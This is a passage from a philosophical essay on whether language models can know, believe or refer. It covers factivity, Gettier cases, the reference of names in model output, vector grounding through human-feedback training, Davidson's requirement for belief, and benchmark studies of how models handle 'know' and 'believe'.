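Necessary truths are an exception to the first four steps of the argument. If two models each have a state that represents 91 as the product of 7 and 13, the state is true in both, because 7 times 13 is 91 in every possible world. An inspector who knows what the state represents can check whether it is true by arithmetic alone. Whether a model knows this fact may still depend on things outside the model, since one model could have learned it from a reliable textbook and its duplicate from a book of random equations in which this one happened to be correct.

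Some facts about the system itself are also exceptions. If a model has a state that represents it as having 32 layers, any exact duplicate that represents the same thing about itself will be right or wrong just as the original is. But many facts about a system concern its surroundings. Two identical models could both have a state that represents them as taking part in a safety test when one of them is actually serving customers. Sutradhar and Roger also gave their model claims about its own situation. They measured only whether its behaviour changed, and do not conclude that it believed the claims.

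### Is knowing a state of mind?

Williamson holds that knowing is a state of mind, though this may seem odd if knowing can depend on a snowstorm in Pennsylvania. He describes a well-informed citizen who has not yet heard that Abraham Lincoln has been assassinated. The citizen reasonably believes that Lincoln is president and that he knows this. He no longer knows it, because Lincoln is dead, but he cannot tell that anything has changed.

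Williamson argues that people can't always tell what state of mind they are in, even when it is an ordinary one. Someone may feel indifferent about a match, then discover from their disappointment that they had been hoping for a different result. Self-pity can make a person mistake an itch for a pain. So the citizen's state of mind may have changed even though he cannot detect it.

This also gives Williamson an answer to a sceptic who says that neither world's model knows who is governor, because the two models are in the same state. If knowing is a state of mind, a subject who knows and a subject who only believes are in different states of mind, even if neither can tell the difference. Williamson does not think that having a true belief is itself a state of mind. He compares it to being a triangle whose sides look equal to the naked eye. Every equilateral triangle has this property, and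 everything that has it is a triangle, but it is not a geometrical property because it depends on human eyesight.

Bricker, drawing on Martin Smith and others, explains why many philosophers resist this view. They may accept that surroundings affect what a belief is about, as in the Twin Earth thought experiment, but there the change takes time and contact with the new substance. If knowing is a state of mind, millions of people who knew that Lincoln was president changed their state of mind the moment he died, however far away they were. Bricker adds that replacing truth with a weaker condition would not remove this dependence on surroundings. He also doubts that such a state can help explain behaviour if it can change without affecting the person.

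The models in the two worlds illustrate this doubt, because both answer "Wolf" and so there is no difference between their answers for knowledge to explain. Williamson replies that knowledge can explain what happens over a longer time. In his example, a burglar searches a house all night because he knows that there is a diamond in it. If he had merely had a true belief that it was in the house, based on a false tip that it was under the bed, he might have looked there and left. This reply barely applies to a model with fixed weights that answers a single question. It is more convincing for a system that acts, checks the results and continues.

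The dispute does not affect what an inspector can find, because on either view whether a model knows something depends partly on the world outside it.

### True by luck

Truth is not enough for knowledge either. One false claim that Sutradhar and Roger used in training was that the Juno space mission discovered in December 2026 that Jupiter's Great Red Spot had vanished. Suppose researchers train a model on documents about this discovery until it passes every test of belief, and Juno then makes the discovery that December. The model's state is then true, but the researchers made the story up, and the model would have had the same state if the spot had remained. So the model doesn't know about the discovery, just as Dharmottara's travellers didn't know that there was water under the rock.

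The model's lack of knowledge does not seem to come from a lack of justification. A person who read the same news in hundreds of apparently independent articles and textbooks would have good reason to believe it. If a model can have justification at all, it is hard to see why this one would not. This would then be a Gettier case.

Suppose a second laboratory waits for the real discovery and then happens to produce exactly the same documents, because the news is true. Its model is identical to the first, and both have the same true internal state. Yet the second model has a better claim to knowledge, because its developers would not have planted the story if the discovery had not happened. We might still doubt that anyone can gain knowledge from invented newspaper articles. But if the second model does know, then inspecting a model's internal states and checking the facts is not always enough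 to tell whether it knows something.

An outdated state can also become true again. A model trained on text up to the end of 2019 may have a state that represents Donald Trump as president now. That state was true until January 2021, false for the next four years and true again from January 2025, while the weights stayed the same. Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time and gets a true belief but not knowledge. The model is in the same position in 2026, unless its prompt supplies newer information. If its state instead represents only that Trump was president in 2019, it has been true all along.

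## What the names in a language model's sentences refer to

The model that answered "Wolf" when asked who governed Pennsylvania in 2024 was wrong about Tom Wolf only if "Wolf" referred to him. Suppose a model writes "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Kurt Gödel proved this in 1931, so the sentence is false if "Peano" refers to the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano. If the name refers to nobody, the sentence isn't about Peano, so it isn't false of him. Like most people who use Peano's name, a model trained only on text has never met him.

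### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean. As Rhee explains in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), they distinguish form from meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks or bytes, and meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.

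In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering the messages. It has never seen a coconut, and it doesn't connect the signal for "coconut" with anything on the islands. Bender and Koller thought the castaways would eventually expose it, for example by asking how to build a coconut catapult.

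Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models often give plausible answers to questions like that one, so they retell the story in a way that the castaways might never notice the change. Many people still feel that the octopus's messages mean something only to the castaways who read them.

The octopus doesn't understand "coconut", any more than the man in the Chinese room understands his characters. But people often refer to things they hardly understand, so the signal could still refer to coconuts.

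### A chain of speakers

Many people have heard only that Peano discovered the axioms of arithmetic named after him. The philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out that Richard Dedekind had found them first. These people are still talking about Peano, and they are wrong about him. If "Peano" referred to whoever fits a speaker's beliefs, they would be talking about Dedekind, and their belief would be true. Kripke's explanation is that people who knew Peano used the name for him, others picked it up from them, and later uses refer to him because they go back through this chain.

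Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied this idea to language models in 2024. If ants crawling over sand happened to trace the letters of "Peano", the pattern would refer to nobody, because nothing connects it with Peano. But a model learns from text in which people used "Peano" to talk about Peano, and its output continues that history of use. Mandelkern and Linzen cautiously conclude that this may be enough for the model's words to refer. Rhee describes Koch's stronger version, on which generated text inherits reference from the training data, at least for proper names and some general terms.

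The octopus's signal for "coconut" also goes back to people talking about coconuts. On this view, then, the octopus might be sending the castaways false messages about coconuts without understanding them.

The argument is weakest where the model takes over the name. Kripke required each new speaker to intend to use a name for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who likes the sound of "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has started a new chain. A model may have no intentions. Defenders can answer that the requirement only serves to exclude new uses like the aardvark's, and that a model which keeps to the ordinary use of "Peano" hasn't started one. But a photocopier that copies the name hasn't started one either, so this answer suggests that the reference belongs to the text and doesn't depend on the machine.

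### The internalist reply

Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy answered Mandelkern and Linzen in the same year. They are internalists, who explain meaning by the concepts in speakers' minds rather than by links between words and things. Internalists hold that people use words to refer to things, and that the words don't refer on their own. Baggio and Murphy also object that chains of use would explain at best a narrow class of expressions, such as names.

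Even names can be hard to match to objects in the world. Noam Chomsky, the best-known internalist, observed that we can describe London as so ugly and polluted that it ought to be destroyed and rebuilt a hundred miles away. That description makes sense, but it is hard to find one object in the world that is a polluted place and could also be rebuilt somewhere else.

Internalists can still agree that someone who asserts Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic is wrong about Peano. On their view, the same sentence in a model's output is like a sentence in a closed book. A reader can use it to think something false about Peano, but until then nobody has referred to him. Its truth-condition would then depend on readers, although an English reader can't make it mean anything at all. So part of the disagreement is about whether words or people refer, and neither answer would settle what a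 state inside the model represents.

### Libraries and new names

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald asked in 2024 whether language models are more like libraries or librarians. "Bibliotechnism" is their name for the theory that models are like libraries, which pass on what people have written without having any views themselves. One objection is that models write sentences that are not in any book. Lederman and Mahowald reply that new sentences can also inherit their meaning from human writing. If a program combines pieces of human sentences about Peano and Turin, the result is still about Peano and Turin.

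Newly coined names are a harder problem. Suppose a user gives a model a table of readings from forty unnamed weather stations. The model writes that it will call the station in row 17 "Larkspur", and then that Larkspur had the coldest night. The second statement seems to be true or false, depending on the readings. But nobody had used "Larkspur" for that station before, so the name can't have inherited its reference from earlier use.

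A defender of the library view can say that "the station in row 17" refers to the station in the usual way because it is made of existing words. But "Larkspur" becomes a name for the station only if somebody adopts it, and a library can't adopt a name. Perhaps the user adopts it by accepting the model's use of it. That wouldn't explain how the name refers to the station if the model were working alone and using it in notes that nobody had read yet.

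Lederman and Mahowald point out that such cases would be easy to explain if the model had beliefs, desires and intentions, because the model itself could then name the station. Interpretationists can accept this explanation, since they hold that a system has such attitudes if and only if assuming that it has them explains its behaviour well. Their view doesn't require the model to be conscious or intelligent, but it raises the same question as McCarthy's thermostat, which is whether attitudes that we ascribe because they explain behaviour well exist independently of the people who want the explanation.

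### The sentence and the state

A program could store 500 sentences from an encyclopaedia, pick a number at random and print the sentence with that number. If it picked 317 and printed "Peano was born in 1858," the sentence would be about Peano, and it would be true. But nothing in the program would be right or wrong about Peano, because only a number would have changed inside it, and that number would have been the same whatever sentence 317 was about.

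Saying that a printed sentence is true or false in English is different from saying that a state inside the machine is. The sentence has derived content, which it gets from English speakers. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right about chains of use, they have explained how a model's sentences can be false of Peano. Their explanation doesn't establish that any of the model's states can be, because the random program's sentences have the same kind of history.

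A sentence and the state behind it can also differ in truth. Suppose a model has a state that correctly represents Dedekind as the first to find the axioms, but its last layers mix up the two names and it prints the false sentence "Peano found them first." People make the same kind of slip in a foreign language, and we don't conclude that they lack the knowledge.

### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière write mainly about a model's internal states. They start from Stevan Harnad's 1990 question of how a computer's symbols could be about anything without people to interpret them. Harnad's example was a person who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more Chinese words, and the learner never finds out which ones refer to horses. Language models compute with vectors, but Coelho Mollo and Millière think the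 models face the same difficulty, which they call the Vector Grounding Problem.

Researchers use the word "grounding" for at least five different things.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects a representation of "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | dogs |
| Sensorimotor | representations of how dogs look, sound and feel |
| Relational | representations of other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
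| Communicative | what the other person in a conversation means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | facts about dogs in a store of information |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. The other kinds of grounding connect one representation with another, which leaves open what gives the second one its meaning. Harnad's solution was to connect symbols with sensory representations, but that doesn't explain what makes a sensory representation represent a dog. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow a partial exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they permit.

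The final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), takes two conditions for referential grounding from function-based theories of content. An internal state must carry information about the thing it refers to, and a selection process must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

The first condition is fairly easy to meet. Uranium has affected what people write, so a model's states can carry information about it through that text. Most people have learned about enriched uranium only from what others said or wrote, and their thoughts are still about uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that people, unlike a model trained only on text, don't depend on such reports for everything.

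The second condition is harder to meet, because the first stage of training only rewards a model for predicting the next token, which depends on language alone. But developers then train chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's simplest example, judges choose the more truthful of two answers, and training makes such answers more likely. States that help the model give true answers survive training because they carry information about the world. On a function-based theory, they can therefore misrepresent it too.

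### What the judges reward

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, give the usual formulas for this kind of training. A separate network, the reward model, gives each answer a score. Developers train it to make

L = −ln σ(r₁ − r₂)

as small as possible on average, where r₁ is the score of the answer that the judges preferred and r₂ the score of the other one. They then adjust the language model to maximise r − βD, where r is the score of its answer, D measures how far the model has moved from its earlier behaviour, and β determines how heavily to penalise that.

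These formulas contain no term for Peano. If the judges had preferred the answer that credits him with Gödel's proof, training would have rewarded that answer. The same problem arose with the X-ray classifier, whose training depended on the label and not on the patient's lungs. Suppose judges compare 1,000 pairs of answers, choosing the true answer 920 times and a false one 80 times because of a misconception. The hypothesis that training favoured states producing true answers fits 920 of these choices, while the hypothesis that it favoured states producing answers the judges believe fits all 1,000.

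Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that something isn't the function just because it fits more of the judges' choices. In the 920 cases, the judges chose as they did because they knew the facts or looked them up, so the facts help to explain why the states survived. This reply is stronger if different judges have different misconceptions, because truth may then be the main thing the rewarded answers have in common. The reply is much weaker if nearly all the judges share a misconception, as they might about Peano.

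A model's training text also contains far more facts than judges could ever ask about. A model may have learned about Peano during the first stage of training without anyone ever judging its answers about him. The feedback could then give its state about Peano a function only indirectly, by selecting a general mechanism for giving accurate answers. This is possible in principle. For example, our eyes have the function of showing us the shapes of things, including things that none of our ancestors saw. But whether it happens in a given model depends on whether the state about Peano is part of such a mechanism.

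Cojocariu objects in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (published in a journal issue dated 2023, though it cites work from 2026) that the model is connected with the world only through the judges. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry whether or not anyone notices, but a model that gives a false answer loses its reward only if a judge prefers a different answer.

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a state can get its meaning through other people and still have that meaning without anyone interpreting it. The same is true of what a child learns about whales from a parent. This answers the objection that a model's meaning is borrowed, but Cojocariu has a further argument. A child can see, touch and follow cats before she learns the word "cat", and Cojocariu holds that language can refer only by connecting with such encounters. On this view, people who have never encountered enriched uranium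 can still refer to it because they have handled stones and metals, but a model trained only on text has had no such encounters.

The question is therefore whether all of a system's content can be second-hand. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model's state about uranium gets its content through other people's representations. A person's representations rest partly on more basic ones in the same head, such as those of edges in the visual cortex, but a text-only model's may rest entirely on ones in other people's heads. The uranium example can't show that second-hand content is enough on its own, because everyone who thinks about uranium also has senses. Cojocariu's account of how children learn doesn't show that theirs is the only way, either.

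Coelho Mollo and Millière also dismiss worries about exactly which content a state has. This may be reasonable when explaining how a model works, but a state can't be false unless its truth-condition is definite enough. In their 2026 summary of the paper, they suggest that a model's states may have contents that don't match human concepts. If so, a model could print a sentence about Peano while the state behind it was about something we have no word for. They say that states with content of their own may be a step towards knowledge, but don't claim that models know anything.

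### Cameras and bodies

If human feedback can connect a text-only model with the world, cameras and bodies are not necessary for reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that cameras and bodies are not sufficient either. In the 2023 version of the paper, they imagine millions of people with implants that record everything those people see, hear and do. A network learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would have extremely rich sensory representations linked to its words, but its task would still be to continue a recording, much as a language model continues a text.

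The first version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* gives the example of CLIP, a network that learned to match images with their captions. Training moves the vectors for an image and its caption closer together and pushes the vectors for mismatched pairs apart. Coelho Mollo and Millière see no obvious way for this training to give CLIP's states the function of representing anything beyond images and captions.

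This verdict seems too harsh, given what they accept elsewhere. They suggest that training on game moves alone can select states that represent the board, because keeping track of the board helps predict the next move. Keeping track of dogs should likewise help a network match pictures of dogs with captions about dogs. They might answer that a board position determines the legal moves, whereas a dog in a picture doesn't determine the caption. But if that difference matters so much, it also counts against the idea that ordinary text prediction gives a model states about dogs.

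Their case about bodies is more convincing. In SayCan, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot to carry out. If the robot drops the apple, the language model doesn't change, because its training never took such results into account. The steps are also goals, which succeed if the robot brings them about, whereas a factual statement has to fit the world as it already is. They do accept that an agent in a virtual room learned to refer to objects there. The agent received an object's name, such as "a dax", while looking at it, and later earned a reward for picking up the right object.

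In the 2026 summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, learn from images, language and movements together. Training preserves some of the models' states because those states help the robot act successfully. A camera or a body can therefore help a system refer to things if training uses what the system records or does through it.

### Referential profiles

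Rhee accepts that reference can pass down a chain of use but thinks chains leave too much unexplained. One chain for "Paris" goes back to the French capital and another to a town in Texas. We can't tell from this which place a model's answer is about, or how the model distinguishes the two.

Rhee proposes that people refer by means of a "referential profile", a structured collection of descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings, social uses and habits of correction that together single out what someone is talking about. We can't look into other people's minds to see what they mean by "Paris", so we judge by how they use the word, answer questions, draw distinctions and accept corrections. A language model lacks memories, perceptions and feelings of this kind, but training turns the patterns that human profiles have left in text into numerical relations among its weights and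 activations. The context determines which of these relations become active. Rhee concludes that models may have a derivative form of reference, which depends on human language and doesn't amount to understanding.

Profiles can't replace the chain in determining what a name refers to. The one thing many people associate with Peano is the discovery of the axioms, which fits Dedekind better. If the profile determined the referent, these people would be referring to Dedekind when they say "Peano". Rhee avoids this problem by keeping the chain and using profiles to explain how a speaker or a model handles an expression in context.

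Researchers could test whether a single internal state determines which Paris a model's answers are about. They could have the model read "Paris" in a story about a Texan ranch and replace its activations at that word with those from a story about the Louvre. If the model then answered questions about the town's language, currency and river with facts about the French city, that would be evidence for such a state. Rhee cites related findings, such as features inside models that respond to particular things like the Golden Gate Bridge, but describes them as indirect evidence.

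### Truth without reference

Most of these views explain the truth of a sentence by what its words refer to. The philosopher Robert Brandom starts from inference instead. On his account, understanding "Peano was Italian" means knowing what follows from it, what would justify it and what it rules out. Names get their meaning from the substitutions they allow. For example, if Peano wrote the *Formulario*, then "Peano was Italian" implies "The person who wrote the *Formulario* was Italian". For Brandom, talk of what "Peano" refers to describes such patterns of inference but does not explain them.

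Arai and Tsugawa think this theory suits language models because the models work with relations among words. They reject truth-conditional semantics, which explains a sentence's meaning by the conditions under which it is true. They argue that truth for a model is relative to its training data, so truth-conditional semantics would make the model's language meaningless. But the data influence which sentences a model writes without affecting what makes those sentences true. A model may credit Peano with Gödel's proof because its training text did, but the English sentence it writes will still be false.

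Arai and Tsugawa propose replacing truth-conditions with a consensus theory of truth for models, based on their interactions with people and the norms they learn from human feedback. On a simple consensus theory, if everyone agreed that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, it would become true that he did. People and machines could then come to know things by all making the same mistake, so this can't be the kind of truth that knowledge requires. Brandom's own theory doesn't have this consequence, because he holds that a whole community can be wrong.

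Another difficulty is that a consistent novel about a mathematician called Peano could support as many inferences as a history book. Brandom's answer relies on Wilfrid Sellars's idea that a sentence's role also includes its connections with perception and action. Seeing rain entitles someone to say that it is raining, and accepting that it is raining may lead them to take an umbrella. A model trained only on text has no connection with perception, so inferentialism may be less favourable to it than Arai and Tsugawa suggest.

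Their approach does suggest a test. If a model writes that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, researchers can check whether it also stops crediting Gödel, dates the proof to Peano's lifetime, and withdraws the claim when someone shows it Gödel's paper. If it did all this, we would have some reason to think the claim had the role of a belief. We would still need something other than these inferences, such as the history of the name or of the model's training, to conclude that the belief was about Peano rather than a character in a novel.

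## Testing whether models treat "know" as implying truth

Some philosophers hold that a creature has beliefs only if it understands that beliefs can be false. They would deny that a model believes anything about Peano, even if it withdrew its claim when shown Gödel's paper. Their condition is more demanding than factivity, which doesn't require a knower to have any thoughts about error.

### Davidson's requirement

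Donald Davidson, who invented Swampman, defended this view in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982). His argument has roughly three steps.

1. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of a belief.
2. Having that concept involves grasping that what someone believes may differ from what is so.
3. Only creatures that communicate in language can grasp this.

It follows that dogs and babies have no beliefs.

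Davidson supported the first step with an example. A man believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds nothing. Davidson held that to be surprised, the man must notice that he believed one thing and now believes another, which is a thought about his own beliefs. He also held that nothing can have beliefs unless it can be surprised in this way. For the third step, he described two speakers who react to the same object and to each other's reactions. They can discover that they disagree about the object, and so get the idea that how things are depends on neither of them. He called this triangulation, and admitted that he didn't know how to prove that it is the only way to get that idea.

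A dog that finds its bowl empty may sniff around the floor for the food. We can explain this by supposing that the dog expected food, without supposing that it has thoughts about its expectations. Davidson answered that the usefulness of such explanations proves little, because we could also explain a heat-seeking missile's path by saying that it wants to hit a plane and believes that turning left will help. The same worry applies to McCarthy's thermostat. But a dog differs from a missile in many ways, such as how much it learns and how many uses it has for what it learns, so it may have beliefs that a missile lacks even if it has no concept of belief.

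### Shanahan's shared world

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) imagines Alice asking a simple chatbot which country is to the south of Rwanda. It correctly answers Burundi. Shanahan accepts that she might casually say the chatbot knew this, but he doesn't think it literally did. The underlying model only predicts which words are likely to come next, and it has "no notion of truth or falsehood". People who disagree about Burundi can look at a map, ask someone or go there, but the model has no access to anything outside itself to check its words against. In his view, training on human feedback doesn't change this, because the result is still a model of which words follow which.

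Shanahan asks what else has to be in place before a machine's sentence can express a belief. He notes that his point is different from Davidson's, which was about whether there can be belief without language. He doesn't claim that no system built on a language model could meet these conditions.

Shanahan claims that the model's internal mechanisms cannot in themselves be sensitive to whether a sentence is true. Taken at face value, this fits badly with later experiments, in which probes separated true from false sentences about cities, including negated ones. Shanahan could reply that this sensitivity comes from people who checked the facts and wrote them down. But most of what anyone knows about uranium also comes from people who did that.

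Shanahan's stronger point is that nothing counts as a belief about the shared world unless its owner can revise beliefs in the light of evidence from that world. He is more tempted to credit beliefs to a whole system that regularly consults a reliable website and uses a method such as ROME to correct the model's weights, though he still thinks such a system is very different from Alice. A system could meet this condition without having the concept of a belief, and so still fail Davidson's test. The dog, for example, revises its expectation when it finds the bowl empty, whether or not it can think about expectations.

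### Chimpanzees, monkeys and small children

Animals seem to know things without having the concept of a false belief. Evidence about what they can grasp comes from experiments on how they treat other animals. *Factive and non-factive mental state attribution* (Nagel, 2017) describes an experiment in which two chimpanzees compete for food. Both watch an experimenter hide good food in one of three containers. The experimenter then either lifts the food and puts it back or moves it to another container, sometimes while a screen blocks the first chimpanzee's view. The first chimpanzee then chooses a container. The second has seen everything except that choice, and can either try for the good food or settle for worse food in a fourth container.

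| What the experimenter does | Does the competitor see it? | What the competitor has |
|---|---|---|
| Lifts the food and puts it back | yes | knowledge |
| Moves the food | yes | knowledge |
| Lifts the food and puts it back | no | a true belief that falls short of knowledge |
| Moves the food | no | a false belief |

The chimpanzees tried for the good food more often when the competitor had not seen what happened. That makes sense in the last case, where the competitor will probably look in the wrong place, but less sense in the third, where the competitor will probably look in the right place and take the food. Six-year-old children distinguished between these two cases, but the chimpanzees didn't, as if they took the competitor to be simply ignorant in both.

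Rhesus monkeys gave a similar result. They expect a person to reach for an object where that person saw it hidden. If the object leaves its hiding place and returns while the person is away, the monkeys no longer seem to expect anything in particular. Nagel concludes that these animals can recognise knowledge to some extent but have little or no ability to recognise belief, whether true or false. She adds that great apes may have a slight ability to recognise belief, since they tend to look towards the place where a deceived person is about to search.

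These experiments test what chimpanzees recognise in others, so they don't directly show that chimpanzees have beliefs of their own. The argument against Davidson needs the further premise that they do. This premise is plausible because a chimpanzee remembers where the food is, plans around a rival, and goes to the wrong container if someone has secretly moved the food. Davidson would have to explain all of this without attributing beliefs to the chimpanzee.

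Young children are an even harder case for Davidson. They usually pass spoken tests about false beliefs at around four. Some psychologists see signs of the ability in where babies look at six or seven months, but others dispute what those measurements show. If the ability develops only at around four, Davidson's requirement implies that a talkative three-year-old who looks for a toy in the wrong drawer has no belief about where the toy is.

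Children also talk about knowing before they talk much about believing. In one study of English-speaking children up to the age of six, "know" was the main verb in 70 per cent of their remarks about what people know or think, and "think" in 26 per cent. Nagel argues that knowledge is easier to attribute than belief because it only requires relating a person to the facts, while attributing a belief requires allowing for ways the world might be but isn't. If she is right, a creature can understand that others have mental states before it understands that those states can be mistaken, and a test of how someone handles "know" may not show whether they understand error.

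### What the word commits a speaker to

Linguists usually ask more of a factive verb than that "Carla knows that the shop is shut" should imply that the shop is shut. They also expect the verb to presuppose the truth of what follows, so that the speaker takes it for granted even in sentences like these:

- Carla doesn't know that the shop is shut.
- Does Carla know that the shop is shut?
- If Carla knows that the shop is shut, she will stay at home.

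All three normally suggest that the shop is shut, but none does if we replace "know" with "think". A speaker can cancel the suggestion by adding that the shop is open, though Nagel finds that "know" then seems to have been the wrong word. Unlike "think", "know" also combines with questions, as in "Carla knows where the shop is".

Even adults don't always follow this pattern, so it would be unfair to expect a language model to. In an experiment that Nagel cites, a researcher whispered with a puppet called Lambchop and then announced, "Lambchop does not know that the toy is in the red box." Only 74 per cent of adults and 39 per cent of three-year-olds took this to mean that the toy was in the red box.

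### Thirteen thousand questions

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested how language models handle "know" and "believe". They began with 1,000 sentences on ten subjects, half true and half altered to make them false. They used each sentence in 13 tasks, which gave 13,000 questions, and tested 15 models on them. In one task, for example, the user writes "I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis" and asks "Do I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis?" The right answer is yes, whether or not the belief is true. The models gave that answer 92.1 per cent of the time for true beliefs but only 54.4 per cent for false ones.

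Another task uses the form "I know that p. Is it true that p?" When p is true, Suzgun and colleagues accept only "yes". They report that models verified true sentences more accurately with a cue such as "I know" than without one (92.1 versus 85.7 per cent). A model should improve in this way if it treats "know" as factive, because the user's statement then implies the answer, but also if it merely trusts confident speakers. Repeating the question with "I am certain that p" would help distinguish these explanations, because that phrase is just as confident but doesn't imply that p is true.

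When p is false, the benchmark sets no right answer to this question, because a model that understands "know" could answer yes or no. It should answer yes if it takes the user's word for p and no if it checks the claim. To detect a misunderstanding, researchers would have to ask the model two questions about the same claim.

| Is it true that p? | Does Ann know that p? | Compatible with factivity? |
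|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes |
| no | no | yes |
| no | yes | no |

Only the last pair of answers conflicts with factivity, and the answer to the first question alone cannot reveal it.

Three more tasks start from "James knows that Mary knows that p." Since knowledge implies truth, it follows that Mary knows that p, and so that p is true. It is less clear whether James knows that p, since he might not have drawn that conclusion. (On Halpern and Moses's definition he would know it automatically.) When p is true, the benchmark therefore accepts both "yes" and "undeterminable" as answers to whether James knows it. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, reports that some models did well on these tasks and others badly. When models answered correctly, they sometimes reasoned that knowledge implies truth and sometimes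 dismissed what James and Mary know as irrelevant.

Suzgun and colleagues conclude that the models lack a robust understanding of the factive nature of knowledge. The models' inconsistent reasoning gives this some support. The models also rarely pointed out that nobody can know a falsehood when a user claimed to know one, and just checked or rejected the claim. This is weaker evidence, because a teacher who hears "I know that Sydney is the capital of Australia" will probably also just reply that it is Canberra, without explaining what "know" means.

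### Newer models and other verbs

The journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 and covered 24 models. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6 per cent for older models. Dolan reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2 per cent on true beliefs to 64.4 per cent on false ones, and that DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent.

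When the believer was James or Mary instead of the user, the newer models confirmed false beliefs 95 per cent of the time. This counts against the possibility that the models treat "believe" as factive, and so deny that someone believes a thing because it is false, as would be correct for "know".

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) offer a better explanation: the models answer the wrong question. They gave the first-person belief task to ten open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), with 18 expressions in place of "believe". The models were right about false beliefs 25.1 per cent of the time when they checked the facts in their written reasoning, and 75.8 per cent when they didn't. When Nguyen and Salim added an instruction that the job was not to check facts, average accuracy on false claims for "believe",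 "think", "suppose" and "am certain" rose from 48.3 to 80.7 per cent. An instruction to check the facts lowered it to 37.2 per cent.

Newer models did not always do better. With "believe", Gemma 3 27B, released in 2025, was right about 97 per cent of false beliefs, while Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, released in 2026, was right about only 33 per cent. When instructed not to check facts, the Qwen model reached 96 per cent, so it could evidently do the task.

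Nguyen and Salim didn't test "know" or the leading commercial models. They included "vaguely remember", which produced the largest gap between true and false claims, at 50 percentage points. The benchmark counts "yes" as the right answer to "Do I vaguely remember that X?" even when X is false, but if remembering is factive, as Williamson holds, "no" is arguably correct. The gap could mean that the models treat remembering as factive, but fact-checking could also explain it, since the gap for "am certain", which isn't factive, was almost as large at 49 points.

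A story can imply what a character believes without stating it, which avoids one weakness of these questions. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) used such a test on 41 open-weight models and found that both models and people were more likely to attribute a mistaken belief to a character when the text used the verb "thinks". Larger models were also more sensitive to what the characters could know, as *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) notes.

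### Recalling a rule

A model can also use these words well because it has read about them. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, on sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." G. E. Moore pointed out that such a sentence can be true but is absurd to assert, because people who assert something present themselves as believing it. Like people, the models generally rated these sentences as more sensible than contradictions but less sensible than ordinary sentences. They accepted them much more often when the speaker was a pupil who was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and so wasn't vouching for it.

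Zheng and colleagues then looked for the source of these judgements. They asked each model what a speaker could say in various situations, and separately which situations a given sentence could come from. The two sets of answers should match if a model understands the sentence by thinking about the speaker, but they didn't. For example, a speaker might have evidence showing that the gate is closed but believe that it is open. When asked what she could say, the models answered only that the gate is not closed. When asked who could say "The gate is closed, but I don't believe that," they still named her. In their written reasoning, the Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name more than 89 per cent of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. A model could learn that "know" is factive in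 the same way, from any introduction to epistemology.

### Using the word and being in the state

A subject can know things without using the word "know" correctly. Many participants in the experiment by Fischer and colleagues credited Steve with knowing something false. Even if they all meant this literally, and so misunderstood the word, we would not conclude that they themselves knew nothing.

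Handling "know" correctly doesn't guarantee knowledge either. A short program could search its input for "knows that" and mark whatever follows as true. It would never break the rule that knowledge implies truth, but given "Ann knows that Wolf is governor", it would have no state about Wolf or Pennsylvania. A language model might have such a state, apply the rule perfectly and still be wrong about who is governor.

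If Davidson is right, a model that doesn't grasp the possibility of error has no beliefs, and so no knowledge on any account that treats knowledge as a kind of belief. These tests would then matter, though the ones about false beliefs would matter more than the ones about "know". The 95 per cent score for James and Mary is weak evidence that a model grasps the possibility of error, because a model can get the answer by noticing that the question repeats the statement.

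A test closer to Davidson's coin example would use the model's own errors. Researchers could let a model answer that Wolf is governor, show it a report of Shapiro's inauguration, and check whether it goes back and corrects other advice it based on that answer. Success would show that the model can trace the effects of a mistake, which is more than confirming that Mary believes what the question has just attributed to her. Davidson would still want to know whether the model and its users were responding to the same world, because a report typed into a conversation only gives the model more text.

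## Does a chatbot know where a garden is?

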